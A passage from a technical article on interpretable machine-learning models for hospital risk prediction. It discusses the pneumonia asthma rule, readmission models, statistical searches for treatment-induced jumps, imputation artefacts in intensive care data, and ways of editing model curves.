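| EBM, tuned | Glass-box model | 1,302 | 22.1% |
| Random forest, tuned | Many decision trees | 1,185 | 25.0% |
| Linear model, tuned | Glass-box model | 1,070 | 32.1% |

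The EBM sits about halfway down the 99 entries. Its rating implies that the tuned LightGBM model would beat it on about two datasets in three, and that the EBM would beat the linear model on about four in five. These wins can be tiny, because Elo counts only how often a model wins. The last column shows the average size of the gaps. If an EBM had an AUC of 0.86 on some dataset, meaning it ranked 14% of patient pairs in the wrong order, and the average gaps applied there, LightGBM would lead it by less than 0.01 and the best model would reach about 0.89. This conversion is rough because the gaps vary between datasets and not all datasets use AUC.

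The tuned models in the table are also blends of several versions with different settings. A blend of EBMs has several sets of curves, so the relevant score for a hospital that wants to read only one set is the default EBM's 1,245. That is still ahead of default XGBoost (1,225) and LightGBM (1,185). The EBM does worse at predicting numbers than categories, and on the 13 datasets with numeric targets, the tuned version trails LightGBM by 365 points.

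A readable model seems to perform almost as well as boosted trees on typical data of this kind. The gap between readable models and tabular foundation models is much larger. Tabular foundation models are neural networks that their developers train in advance, often on many artificial tables. To make a prediction, such a network takes in a hospital's past records along with the new patient's and estimates the outcome without further training. Cheng and colleagues' model for predicting categories has almost 29 million parameters. It has no feature curves for a doctor to inspect, and its prediction for a patient depends on which past records someone supplies.

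In 2025, Erickson and colleagues found that foundation models were strongest on small datasets, and the ones they tested could handle only limited amounts of data. By October 2026, foundation models held the top ten places on the full leaderboard. The Pittsburgh team had 9,847 training patients, which is small by today's standards, so a similar team now might have to give up more accuracy to keep a readable model than the Pittsburgh team did in the 1990s.

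Part of a black-box model's lead on hospital data could still be useless for deciding who gets care. TabArena tests models on random splits of the data, so a model would gain Elo points by learning more patterns like the asthma rule than an EBM did.

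## What a readable model found in pneumonia and readmission data

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues went back to the Pittsburgh pneumonia records to see whether the new kind of GAM could match the accuracy of black-box methods while still showing people patterns like the asthma rule. They also fitted it to a much larger set of modern records to predict which patients would be readmitted within 30 days of going home. The pneumonia model was small enough for a doctor to look through every graph. The readmission model had more than 4,000 terms, and the group examined it mainly through the scores of three patients.

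### Accuracy on the two datasets

For pneumonia, the group kept the 1990s project's split of 9,847 training and 4,352 test patients. Their GA2M had 56 terms. The table gives each model's AUC on the test patients. LogitBoost, like XGBoost, builds many small decision trees in sequence.

| Model | Type | Pneumonia | 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Glass-box | 0.843 | 0.752 |
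| Random forest | Black-box | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | Black-box | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| GAM | Glass-box | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | Glass-box | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The GA2M had the highest AUC on pneumonia, although the group acknowledged that the differences were not huge. Its AUC was about 0.014 higher than that of logistic regression. This means that, among 1,000 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, it gives the higher risk to the patient who died in about 14 more pairs. The published table has no margins of error. By the standard formula, an AUC measured on a test set with 451 deaths has a standard error of about 0.011, but a comparison of two models on the same patients is more precise.

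A later rerun supports the ranking. Chang and colleagues, including Caruana, split the same 14,199 patients at random five times and averaged the results. An EBM without pair terms scored 0.853, XGBoost 0.848, a random forest 0.845 and ordinary logistic regression 0.837, and each model's score varied by 0.005 to 0.008 between runs. A spline GAM scored 0.852, whereas in the 2015 paper the splines' accuracy was closer to that of logistic regression.

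Caruana said in 2017 that the GA2M was as accurate as the best neural networks the project had trained on these data. But if those networks really beat logistic regression by about 0.02, they were slightly more accurate than the GA2M.

### Illnesses that seemed to protect patients

In the new model, as in the 1990s project, asthma lowers the predicted risk of death. Caruana and colleagues presented this as a true pattern whose cause they knew. They then found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lower it, which no one on the 1990s project had noticed.

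They were less sure about these two, but suspected that patients with lung disease or chest pain, like those with asthma, might get earlier and more aggressive care. They proposed removing or editing the two terms only if further investigation confirmed this. Two years later Caruana assumed that the chest pain pattern was real, and added that such patients are probably already in regular contact with doctors. Neither account includes figures on the care these patients received. A decade after the first paper, Lengerich and colleagues estimated that chest pain lowers the odds of death by more than 30% in these records, compared with 20% for asthma and 18% for chronic lung disease. These estimates make the pattern hard to doubt, but they do not identify its cause.

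Chest pain could also look protective even if treatment played no part. Patients too confused or breathless to describe pain may have none recorded. If the database treated "no chest pain" and "not mentioned" alike, as it did for asthma, the group without chest pain would include some of the sickest patients.

Other illnesses affected the predicted risk of death as doctors would expect. Cancer raises it considerably. The group suggested that the cancer may have led to the pneumonia, or that the pneumonia may be a sign of late-stage cancer. In the pair term for age and cancer, cancer adds the most risk for the youngest adults and less for older ones, while for patients without cancer the risk rises with age. The group thought this probably reflected the difference between childhood and adult cancers. Risk rises slowly as the number of other diseases goes from one to three, then stays flat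 or dips, and climbs steeply above six, but the error bars are wide enough that it could be roughly constant from three to eight.

### Jumps in the age curve

The group studied the age curve most closely. It is flat at about −0.27 up to age 50 and rises slowly until 66. It then climbs quickly, crossing zero at about 70 and reaching +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86. It jumps slightly at 67 and 86 and drops above 100.

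Caruana and colleagues thought the jump at 67 might be real, because the error bars around it are fairly narrow. Many patients would have retired at about 65, and retirement could change how active they are, what insurance they have and how soon they see a doctor. Delay matters because pneumonia responds well to antibiotics but can kill if untreated. The records have no feature for retirement, and Caruana noted on a later slide that they should.

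They found the jump at 86 harder to explain. Doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, perhaps without realizing it, in a way that raises their death rate. The jump might also be an artefact of the model, since the error bars widen from 86 onwards. They suggested refitting the model to other samples to see whether the jump persisted. *GAM Changer* (2021), which presents a tool for editing GAMs, describes another GAM for the same 14,199 patients, in which the predicted likelihood of death rises by 4.89% between 86 and 87. The jump therefore appears in more than one fit, but only testing it on new patients could show whether it holds outside this database.

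If doctors did give the over-85s less care, the jump in risk is the reverse of the asthma rule, because weaker care made these patients look higher-risk than they would be with full treatment. In a model for admissions, this error would at least push very old patients towards a hospital bed. But if a hospital used the model to reserve intensive care for those most likely to survive, the error would harm very old patients.

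The group thought that the drop in risk above age 100 was probably not real. Very few patients were 95 or older, so the model may have learned chance differences between them, and the error bars between 90 and 106 are wide enough to fit a flat line. In a footnote, the group suggested that people who live past 100 possibly include a rare group whose genes help them survive. *GAM Changer* reports the same drop in XGBoost and random forest models of these patients, where it is harder to detect. This agreement is weak evidence that the drop is real, because all the models learned from the same few centenarians. It does support the 2015 group's guess that black-box models learn such details too and that people don't see them. In his 2017 slides, Caruana lists "Age 105 is safer than Age 95" among the things the model had learned, without the doubts in the paper.

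The group was also surprised that the curve does not keep rising after 85. They offered three explanations: treatment works as well on patients over 85 as on slightly younger ones, something other than pneumonia is more likely to kill people at that age, or the risk does rise and the model failed to learn it.

### Measurements stored as zero

The heart rate graph shows high risk for very slow rates (10 to 30 beats a minute) and very fast ones (125 to 200), but oddly no difference in risk between 40 and 120. When the group checked the data, they found that no patient had a recorded heart rate in that range, and that 91% had a rate of 0. They concluded that the database had stored every normal rate as 0, along with the missing ones. This explanation is an inference, but it is hard to think of another one.

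Unlike with the asthma rule, the model has learned nothing false here. The group did not know what risk the model should predict for a real patient with a heart rate of 80. A hospital that connected the model to its monitors would send it values between 40 and 120 for most patients, but the model was never fitted to such values, so the hospital would first have to convert them to 0. This problem does not lower the AUC, because the test patients' records used the same coding.

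The graph for blood urea nitrogen (BUN), a test that can reveal kidney damage, has a related problem. Most patients have a value of 0 here too, and the model gives them a lower risk. The group took this to mean that doctors don't usually order the test for patients who look healthy. The rest of the curve agrees with medical knowledge, with low risk below 30 and higher risk from 50 to 200. But the zero partly reflects the doctor's first impression of the patient, and a hospital that tested everyone would lose that information. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* calls this "informative missingness" and argues that choices about which tests to order, and when, are one reason models fail at new hospitals.

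### Reading the curves as causes

The curves accurately describe how the model makes its predictions, but Caruana and colleagues warned against reading them as causal. A detail such as the jump at age 67 could come from overfitting (learning chance quirks of the training data), a correlation or interaction with other recorded features, an unrecorded factor, or a real event such as retirement. They wrote that it was not yet clear which of these applied. They claimed only that the model lets people look into the data and raise questions, which take further investigation to answer. They thought adding causal analysis would be very useful but difficult. *GAM Changer* likewise calls for causal experiments to find the true effect of age on pneumonia risk.

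*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* credits the 2015 work with exposing the asthma problem but criticizes the group for patching the weights that looked wrong instead of pointing out that the admission decision needs a different prediction.

This criticism is only partly fair. The 2015 paper does explain that people with asthma are at much higher risk if they are not hospitalized, and it describes repairs without reporting results for a repaired model. But it leaves out the assumption about low-risk inpatients, which the 1990s team had stated openly. Repairing three terms would not remove that assumption, because the other curves also describe patients in hospital care. The fever curve, for example, shows how often patients with a high fever die when a hospital is treating them.

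### The readmission model

The readmission records came from a large hospital, which Caruana's slides identify as NewYork-Presbyterian. The group trained the model on 195,901 patients from 2011 and 2012 and tested it on 100,823 from 2013. Each patient had 3,956 features, including laboratory results, summaries of doctors' notes and details of earlier stays. In these data, 8.91% of patients returned within 30 days. Hospitals with unusually high readmission rates pay penalties, so they have a reason to predict who will come back.

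Testing on a later year is harder than testing on a random split, as was done with the pneumonia data, because it can reveal patterns that fade as practice changes. But it cannot reveal a flawed rule that depends on care the hospital kept giving. The GA2M scored 0.783, about the same as LogitBoost's 0.784 and well above logistic regression's 0.752. Training took two to three days on ten computers, even with only 10 rounds of bagging.

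The finished readmission model had 4,456 terms, which implies about 500 pair terms on top of the single features. At a minute per graph, a doctor could review the pneumonia model in under an hour but would need about 74 hours for the readmission model. Caruana and colleagues instead chose three patients and showed the six terms that raised each one's risk the most.

The first patient had a 93% predicted chance of readmission. Of the top six terms, the first four were counts of earlier hospital stays, including 40 in total and 19 in the past year. The other two were large doses of an antibiotic and of a heart drug, which suggested a lasting infection and heart disease. The second patient's predicted chance was also 93%, but all six terms were drugs, most of them for cancer or the side effects of cancer treatment. The group inferred that the patient was having aggressive chemotherapy and that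 the cancer might not be responding. The third patient was close to average at 8.7%, and the six terms were small, including a cancer of the womb that surgeons can often cure and an ordinary blood test result.

These lists are a reasonable way to explain a prediction to a doctor who knows the patient, but the warning about causes applies to them. Prednisone, a drug that suppresses the immune system, raises the second patient's score the most. Stopping it would not necessarily make readmission less likely, because the drug is mainly a sign of how sick the patient is.

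The lists have serious gaps as an audit of the model. The six terms for the second patient add about 1.54 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of readmission by more than four (the paper says they triple the odds). But going from the average risk to 93% takes an increase of nearly 4.9 in the log-odds. The six terms account for a little under a third of that rise, and the same is true for the first patient. Hundreds of smaller terms could make up the rest. The group acknowledged that six terms cannot fully explain a prediction.

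The order of the list matters even more. The asthma rule lowers risk, so a term like it would come at the bottom of a patient's list, and the published lists include only the top. The third patient's six listed terms add about 0.2, yet the predicted risk is slightly below average, so unlisted terms must be lowering it. An auditor looking for patients whom the model wrongly rates as low-risk would need to see the bottom of each list.

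In the readmission data, the two patterns most like the asthma rule appeared in the model's risk curves. A few recent outpatient visits raise the risk of readmission, but 100 to 200 in a year lower it. The group's explanation is that patients with so many visits, many of them on dialysis, are already getting regular care. Newborns up to two months old also have a lower risk, partly because hospitals don't send them home if they seem to be in danger. The group did not treat either pattern as a problem, and neither is one for predicting readmissions. But a hospital that used low scores to cut back on dialysis visits or send newborns home sooner would remove the care that produced those scores.

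For models this large, the group suggested ranking the terms by importance so that experts could review the most important ones first. Possible measures include how much the AUC falls without the term and the largest contribution it makes for any patient. A flawed rule could rank low on both measures. Asthma's contribution of about −0.2 is small next to the full point that a very high fever adds, and a rule about a rare illness barely affects the AUC even if it is dangerous for the few people who have it.

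### What the readable model added

On the pneumonia data, the GA2M was modestly more accurate than logistic regression, mostly because of its finer curves. When it used the same hand-drawn ranges from doctors as the logistic regression, its AUC was only about 0.005 higher. The ten pair terms raised the AUC by about 0.003 over the plain GAM.

The new method was not needed to spot the suspicious effects of asthma, chronic lung disease and chest pain. These are yes-or-no features, so a logistic regression gives each a single weight, and a negative weight is as easy to see as a downward step on a graph. Lengerich and colleagues found that the effects did not depend on the type of model, so a logistic regression that included all three features would very probably have given them negative weights.

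Caruana explains that the 1990s team did not know about chest pain because the rule learner had not produced a rule for it. But the team also had a logistic regression that anyone could read. Either the method for choosing its variables had dropped chest pain, or nobody had questioned the weight it gave chest pain. The 2015 group had a full set of graphs on one scale. It also remembered the asthma rule, which may have helped as much as the graphs did.

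The age details are a clearer gain. The doctors' age ranges included 64 to 68, 84 to 88, and 89 and over. The jump at 67, the jump at 86 and the drop above 100 each fall inside one of these ranges, so the logistic regression could not have shown any of them. The group was also least sure about these findings. The gap in heart rates was certain and mattered to anyone who wanted to use the model, but a simple chart of the recorded values would have shown it.

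On readmission, the GA2M's gain in accuracy over logistic regression was 0.031, more than twice its gain on pneumonia, but nobody had read the whole model. A logistic regression with 3,956 weights would also have been impractical to check in full. A hospital could justify choosing a GA2M of that size for its accuracy and its explanations for individual patients, but it could not yet claim that anyone had checked the whole model for flawed rules.

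## Statistical searches for suspicious curves in intensive care data

Hospital staff who cannot read 4,456 graphs could have a computer pick out the ones that need attention. In November 2025, Lengerich and colleagues published a method that searches the curves of a GAM for two shapes that treatment tends to produce. They applied it to the Pittsburgh pneumonia records and to intensive care records from a hospital in Boston. They used the effects of treatment as clues to where care changes and where it may be starting too late. They did not try to remove those effects from the data, because that would require knowing everything that led doctors to treat each patient.

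### Jumps and reversals

Doctors often start a treatment when a measurement passes a fixed number. APACHE II and SOFA, two scores that grade how sick intensive care patients are, both have a cut-off at 3.5 mg/dL for creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The risk of death should rise smoothly as the kidneys fail, so a sudden change in the death rate at a round number suggests that patients on either side of that number get different care. Lengerich and colleagues call such a change a discontinuity. They also look for reversals, where risk falls as a measurement gets worse, and call these counter-causal.

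They found both shapes in the pneumonia records. Risk jumps when systolic blood pressure (the higher reading) drops below 80. It rises quickly as BUN, a blood test for kidney damage, goes from 30 to 40 mg/dL, then stays level up to 80. The change at 40 is sharper for men than for women, whose risk climbs steadily from 30 to 50. They inferred that doctors followed the threshold more strictly for men, but gave no treatment records for these patients to support this.

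Creatinine shows a reversal, as risk is lowest near 1 mg/dL, peaks at about 3.5 and is lower again above 5, a level that indicates advanced kidney failure. The lower odds of death with chest pain, asthma and chronic lung disease are also reversals, but these conditions are recorded only as present or absent, so they have no curve to search. Lengerich and colleagues warn that an automated system could do more than neglect such patients. It might recommend withholding treatment to keep creatinine high if it took the low-risk end of the curve as a target.

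### Simulating the effect of a threshold

The group simulated eight cases to see how treatment could produce these shapes, combining four assumptions about what treatment does with two about how doctors use a threshold. Treatment could hold risk flat, limit it, lower the measurement, or give the same benefit at every value. Doctors could follow the threshold strictly or treat it as loose guidance.

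The invented numbers below show the flat case. Without treatment, risk rises by 2 percentage points for each unit of a blood marker. With treatment, it is always 10%, because the treatment has risks of its own. The best marker value at which to start treatment is therefore 5, where the two risks are equal, but doctors start at 7. In the last column, they use 7 only as a guide, and the share of patients they treat rises evenly from none at 6 to all at 8.

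| Marker | Risk untreated | Risk treated | Observed, strict threshold | Observed, loose threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 10% | 8% | 8% |
| 5 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 6 | 12% | 10% | 12% | 12% |
| 6.5 | 13% | 10% | 13% | 12.3% |
| 7 | 14% | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| 8 | 16% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

With the strict threshold, observed risk climbs to almost 14% and then drops to 10% at 7. Patients between 5 and 7 would have done better with treatment. With the loose threshold, risk peaks at about 6.5 and then falls without a jump, which is a reversal. If doctors started treatment too early, at 3, risk would jump from 6% to 10%.

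If treatment started at exactly 5, the observed curve would rise to 10% and stay there without a jump or reversal, even though every patient above 5 owed their low risk to treatment. A search for jumps and reversals can therefore find badly placed treatment thresholds, but would miss a well-placed one that hides just as much danger.

Jumps are also better evidence of the effects of care than reversals are. Patients with values of 6.9 and 7.1 are nearly alike, so a sharp difference in their death rates probably comes from their care. When the death rate falls over a wide range of values, the patients at either end may differ in many other ways.

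### The two tests

The search starts from an EBM, which Lengerich and colleagues found about as accurate as XGBoost and neural networks on these data. It then checks every threshold on every curve.

To test for a jump at a threshold, the method replaces the curve near it with a straight line. Let t₋ and t₊ be the neighbouring thresholds on either side, and y₋ and y₊ the heights of the curve there. Between t₋ and t₊, the smoothed curve is:

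f̃(x) = y₋ + (y₊ − y₋) × (x − t₋) / (t₊ − t₋)

Everywhere else it equals the original curve f. The test statistic is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

T = log P(outcomes | f) − log P(outcomes | f̃)

A large positive T means that a jump fits the recorded deaths better than a slope does. The article then replaces T with a simpler sum over patients, but that sum omits part of the likelihood of a yes-or-no outcome, so anyone reusing the test should compute the full difference.

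Detecting a small jump takes many patients. Suppose the creatinine curve drops from +0.2 to −0.1 at a creatinine of 3.5, and the smoothed version slopes between the same heights from 3.0 to 4.0. At 3.4 the original curve gives +0.2 and the smoothed one +0.08. For patients otherwise at the pneumonia baseline of −2.1, these mean risks of 13.0% and 11.7%. If 1,000 such patients had a creatinine of 3.4 and 130 of them died, as the jump predicts, T would be only about 0.8. That number of deaths would be about 2.2 times as likely under the jump as under the slope, which is weak evidence for the jump.

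The test for reversals uses the slope of the curve around each threshold:

s = (y₊ − y₋) / (t₊ − t₋)

(The published formula has an evident misprint in the numerator.) The method keeps only the signs of the slopes, discards the zeros, and applies changepoint detection, which finds where a sequence switches from one pattern to another. In the sequence + + + + − − −, it would place the switch after the fourth sign. Because only the signs count, a long, shallow fall can register as clearly as a steep one, so someone still has to check how large the fall is.

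Bagging, again with 100 rounds, gives confidence intervals for both tests. The main article presents the curves that the group judged important. It does not report how many thresholds the search flagged, or how many it would flag in data with no treatment effect. The second number matters because Chang and colleagues found that tree-based models can produce jumps even where the true curve in a simulation is smooth.

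### Why the search ignores valleys

Many measurements, such as blood sodium and creatinine, are healthy in the middle of their range and dangerous on both sides. For creatinine, risk is lowest at 1 mg/dL. The changepoint test would detect the change of direction at the bottom of each of these risk curves, and reporting these changes would fill the results with ordinary physiology.

Lengerich and colleagues therefore search only for peaks, where risk rises and then falls. It is hard to think of a biological reason why moderately bad kidney function should be more dangerous than very bad kidney function, so a peak suggests another cause, such as treatment. The search works better for laboratory measurements than for features such as age, where risk could peak and then fall because people who reach the oldest ages are unusually hardy. It would also miss a valley that treatment had created or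 deepened.

### Three generations of intensive care records

The group then compared three versions of MIMIC to see whether the signs of treatment had changed as practice developed. MIMIC is a widely used database of intensive care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MIMIC-II supplied 24,509 hospital stays, MIMIC-III 27,349 and MIMIC-IV 76,540.

The curves for blood urea nitrogen (BUN) and age became smoother. In MIMIC-II, risk rises sharply as BUN goes from 20 to 35 mg/dL and then stays roughly level up to 100, but the effect of BUN is much smaller in the newer records. The group credits better treatment and the use of BUN in scores that combine several measurements. The jumps in the age curve at 50, 55 and 60 have faded, but a rise at 80 remains in all three versions. The group suggests that changing how hospitals treat elderly patients could reduce it.

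The reversal in the sodium curve persists in all three versions. Risk is low between 135 and 145 mEq/L and rises on both sides, but it starts to fall at 150, a level that marks moderately severe excess sodium. Patients above 155 are at lower risk than patients at 145, the upper edge of the healthy range. In MIMIC-IV, the only version for which the group shows treatment records, patients above 150 more often received water and fluids that dilute the sodium, such as dextrose solution and half-strength saline. The group concludes that doctors treat severe cases aggressively and mild ones too little. A hospital that used the curve to set priorities would move treatment away from the patients who were benefiting most from it.

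The fall in risk at high creatinine levels is stronger in MIMIC-IV than in MIMIC-III. In MIMIC-IV, risk is highest between 3 and 5 mg/dL, and patients with severely raised levels have a lower risk than those with healthy levels. Under APACHE II, risk keeps rising with creatinine. The treatment that may explain the fall is continuous renal replacement therapy, a slow form of dialysis that runs around the clock. Its use increases sharply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6 mg/dL. The second increase fits the fall in risk well, but the first fits less well because it comes at the start of the range where risk is highest.

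The comparison over time has some weaknesses. Lengerich and colleagues describe the records as covering three decades, but *Swarm Learning And Clinical Data*, a paper that used the same databases, dates MIMIC-III to 2001–2012 and MIMIC-IV to 2008–2019. The two overlap, and according to *BOLD*, which describes a dataset built partly from them, the same patient may appear in both under identifiers that cannot be linked. Differences between them therefore probably give a blurred picture of how care changed. Lengerich's group also kept any feature available in at least two of the three versions, so the models may not all have had the same features. A curve such as the one for BUN can flatten because another feature accounts for part of its effect.

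The researchers also acknowledge that intensive care may not represent the rest of medicine, that their model of how doctors decide is simple, and that some apparent jumps may come from ranges with few patients. They do not propose replacing scores such as APACHE II, which doctors need for quick decisions, and they say that only prospective studies (which follow patients forward from a planned start) could establish that a threshold causes deaths.

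### What dialysis trials add

Lengerich and colleagues infer from the creatinine curve that giving dialysis to more patients with lower creatinine could improve outcomes. Randomized trials of a closely related idea have had discouraging results.

The largest trial of when to start dialysis is STARRT-AKI, which ran at 168 centres in 15 countries. It assigned critically ill patients with severe acute kidney injury to start dialysis within 12 hours of qualifying, or to wait until a conventional reason arose or the injury persisted. Patients could qualify with a creatinine as low as 1.13 mg/dL for women and 1.47 for men. Zampieri, da Costa and colleagues (2022) analysed 2,927 of its patients in *A Bayesian reanalysis of the Standard versus Accelerated Initiation of Renal-Replacement Therapy*. Deaths within 90 days differed by about 0.1 percentage points between the groups, with a plausible range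 from about 3.3 points in one direction to 3.4 in the other. Patients who started early probably had fewer days alive without dialysis, and in the original trial more survivors in the early group still depended on it after 90 days.

Earlier trials had similar results. *Timing of initiation of renal replacement therapy in acute kidney injury* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) pooled 18 of them, with 2,856 patients in total. The risk of death with early dialysis was 0.98 times the risk with delayed dialysis, with a margin of error from 0.89 to 1.08.

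These trials compared earlier with later dialysis and did not test every kind of patient with creatinine between 3 and 5. But they make it unlikely that dialysis at lower levels would flatten the peak as the curve seems to suggest. In the table above, treated patients had a 10% risk at every value of the marker, but the risk after a real treatment can vary with the marker.

Treatment may not be the main reason why patients with higher creatinine can have lower mortality. *Association between predialysis creatinine and mortality in acute kidney injury patients* covers 1,600 intensive care patients who all received dialysis, so who got dialysis cannot explain differences in their outcomes. Of those with creatinine below the median of 4 mg/dL before dialysis, 44.9% died within 30 days, against 21.9% of those above it. Muscle produces creatinine, so frail patients who have lost muscle can have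 low levels despite failing kidneys, and extra fluid in the body dilutes it. Some patients with very high levels may be on long-term dialysis, and their creatinine is high even when they are stable.

If causes like these explain part of the reversal, some patients with high creatinine really are at lower risk. A hospital that attributed the whole reversal to dialysis and corrected the model accordingly would overstate these patients' risk.

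### A sudden drop at the average

Data preparation can also cause a sharp drop in a model's risk curve. Models for MIMIC-II include the P/F ratio, which measures how well a patient's lungs move oxygen from the air into the blood. Low values mean poor lung function, and risk falls as the ratio rises towards 1,000. But at 332 the curve drops suddenly and then climbs back. Chang and colleagues traced the drop to mean imputation, which replaces missing values with the average of the recorded ones.

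*Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) gives a fuller account, with a slightly different average of 323.6. Doctors can check blood oxygen roughly by pinching a fingertip and watching how fast the colour returns. If it returns quickly, they don't measure the P/F ratio. In these data, 60% of patients had no measurement, and most of them had healthy lungs. Imputation gave them all the average ratio, which indicates impaired lungs. The model correctly learned that people with this exact value rarely die.

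Replacing missing ratios with the average misleads doctors about the few patients whose true ratio is close to the average. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 patients have no measurement and 4% of them die, while 5 patients have a true ratio close to the average and 20% of them die. The model is trained on 605 patients at about the same value, of whom 25 died, and gives all of them a risk of 4.1%. This is nearly right for the 600 patients and far too low for the other 5. As with the mixture of treatments behind the asthma rule, the model gives one number to two groups with different risks, and test scores do not expose the error.

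Chen and colleagues point out that redrawing the curve cannot repair this, because the healthy and the sick patients are at the same point on it. Someone has to go back to the data and give missing values their own code, such as −1.

### Detecting imputed values automatically

Chen and colleagues built a detector for such cases. Filling gaps with the average leaves the average unchanged, so the detector knows where to look, and only has to judge whether the curve has an unusual spike there. For bins of equal width, it scores each bin in proportion to:

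(height of the bin before) + (height of the bin after) − 2 × (height of the bin itself)

The score is 0 for a steady slope with heights 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and 1.4 for heights 0.3, −0.4 and 0.3. The full formula also adjusts for bins of different widths. An outlier-detection algorithm called Isolation Forest then compares the scores from all the curves and flags the most extreme 5%. If the score for the bin that contains the average is among them, the detector reports a potentially harmful imputation. The same procedure works for missing values filled with the median.

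On MIMIC-II the detector flagged 4 of 13 numeric features. One was heart rate, where the spike was so small that the researchers had not noticed it by eye. The detector correctly flagged none of the features with no missing values. For a feature with imputed values, a clean result means only that the imputed patients' risk is close to that of their neighbours on the curve.

More sophisticated imputation can do more damage than filling in the average. MissForest predicts each missing value from the patient's other features with a random forest, and nearest-neighbour imputation uses the average value from the most similar patients. Both learn from patients whose P/F ratio doctors chose to measure, who tend to be sicker. On MIMIC-II, both therefore gave healthy patients a wide range of ratios well below 1,000. This lowered the predicted risk for sick patients with ratios anywhere from 0 to 800,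 instead of only near the average, and left no single spike at a known place for the detector to check.

To expose the problem, Chen and colleagues add a large constant to every imputed value before training, so that imputed and measured values cannot overlap. The EBM then learns a separate curve for each group, and the researchers shift the imputed curve back to draw both on the same axis. For the P/F ratio, patients whose values were imputed by MissForest had a much lower risk than patients with the same measured values.

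### What a missing value means

Giving missing values their own code avoids the mixture, but it can cause problems later. In the pneumonia data, normal heart rates were stored as 0. Chen and colleagues report that their EBM assigns a contribution of −0.04 to patients coded 0 and +0.22 to heart rates from 38 to 125, a range with no data. If a hospital entered real heart rates, the predicted odds of death for patients with a normal pulse would therefore rise by about 30%.

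Whether a code for missing values is safe to rely on depends on why the values are missing. If they are missing purely by chance, patients without a measurement should have average risk, and because EBM curves average zero, the contribution for "missing" should be close to zero. Chen and colleagues test this by dividing the contribution by its standard error, and treat a ratio above about 2 or below about −2 as evidence that the values are not missing purely by chance. In MIMIC-II, they found such evidence for bilirubin, a measure of liver function.

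Chen and colleagues compared their test with the standard one, Little's test, on simulated gaps in the age column. Where the gaps were random, a test at the usual 5% level should raise a false alarm about 5% of the time. Little's test raised one in 3.5% to 7% of the datasets. The new test raised one in 8% when a tenth of the values were missing, and in 0.5% when a fifth or more were. Where the gaps depended on other features, Little's test detected the dependence every time and the new test in about 90% of the datasets. Because Little's test stayed close to its intended error rate and missed nothing in these simulations, the main advantage of the new test is that people can see the result on the curve, although Chen and colleagues stress that it raises fewer false alarms when many values are missing. The new test would also miss gaps that depend on other features but happen to leave the missing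 group at average risk.

An EBM can also learn to predict which patients lack a measurement. Its AUC was above 0.84 for 7 of the 9 MIMIC-II features with missing values, including 0.98 for sodium and 0.99 for urea. The curves suggest why the missing values are predictable. Sodium is much more likely to be missing if bilirubin is also missing, because the larger standard blood panel includes both tests. Urea is more likely to be missing for patients with a temperature between 36°C and 37.5°C, probably because doctors saw less reason to order a blood test.

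These habits can change, and then the code for "missing" describes different patients. Chen and colleagues found an example in United States records of births and infant deaths for 2013. About 10% of the records had no entry for the father's education, because some areas still used the 1989 version of the birth certificate, which did not include it. Infants in those records had a slightly lower risk than average, and the test rejected chance as the explanation, so the areas probably differed in other ways. As more areas adopted the newer certificate, the group without an entry would shrink, and a model trained on the 2013 records would apply what it had learned about that group to a different mix of families.

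## Editing a flawed rule and what the edit costs

Someone who finds a suspicious curve in an EBM, by reading the graphs or running a search, can edit it by hand, overwriting some of the numbers in its lookup table without retraining the model. According to InterpretML's *What the FAQ*, changing an entry changes every prediction for patients in that part of the graph. The edit takes seconds, but choosing the new number is harder because it can't come from the records that produced the flawed rule.

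### The editing operations

The simplest edit sets a term to zero. The asthma term lowers the predicted odds of death by 20%, which takes an average pneumonia patient's predicted risk from 10.9% to 8.9%. Zeroing the term brings the risk back to 10.9%, as if nobody had recorded the asthma. The edit also removes the score of about +0.02 for patients without asthma, which lowers an average patient's predicted risk by about 0.2 percentage points.

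Suppose a hospital sends home every patient whose predicted risk is below 10%. Before the edit, it would send home a patient with asthma if their other features alone put their risk below 12.2%. After the edit, the limit for these patients is 10%, as for everyone else. The edit therefore changes the decision only for patients with asthma whose other features put them between 10% and 12.2%, and those with otherwise mild signs still go home.

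Caruana and colleagues also suggested redrawing the asthma term so that it raises risk. In the earlier invented example, 30% of patients with asthma and 12% of the others died under ordinary care. Asthma therefore multiplied the odds of death by about 3.1, so the corrected score might have to be roughly +1.1. An expert would have to supply that number from outside the records.

The other operations are for curves with many bins. The invented curve below covers five ranges of a measurement. Risk should rise with the measurement, but the curve dips in the middle.

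| | Range 1 | Range 2 | Range 3 | Range 4 | Range 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 300 | 100 | 300 | 100 | 50 |
| Original curve | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Ranges 2 to 4 levelled | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Interpolated from 1 to 5 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Levelling gives all the selected bins the same height, here that of the leftmost one. Interpolation draws a straight line between the two ends and ignores everything the model learned in between. Isotonic regression finds the rising curve that is closest to the original. If *n* is the number of patients in a bin, *f* the original height and *g* the new one, it minimizes

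Σ *n* × (*g* − *f*)²

on the condition that *g* never falls from one bin to the next. The usual algorithm moves from left to right. Wherever a bin is lower than the one before, it replaces both with their average, weighted by the number of patients, and checks again for drops. Here it merges ranges 2 and 3 into (100 × 0.40 + 300 × 0.20) / 400 = 0.25.

Isotonic regression changes the curve as little as possible and keeps its average the same, but to do so it lowers the score of the 100 patients in range 2. If treatment caused the dip at range 3, the risk without treatment should be at least 0.40 there, and the isotonic curve is too low for everyone in ranges 2 to 4. In this example, levelling and interpolation both raise the average score by about 0.08. Near the pneumonia baseline, this would add about 0.8 percentage points to the average predicted risk unless someone reset the baseline.

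### Forcing a trend during training

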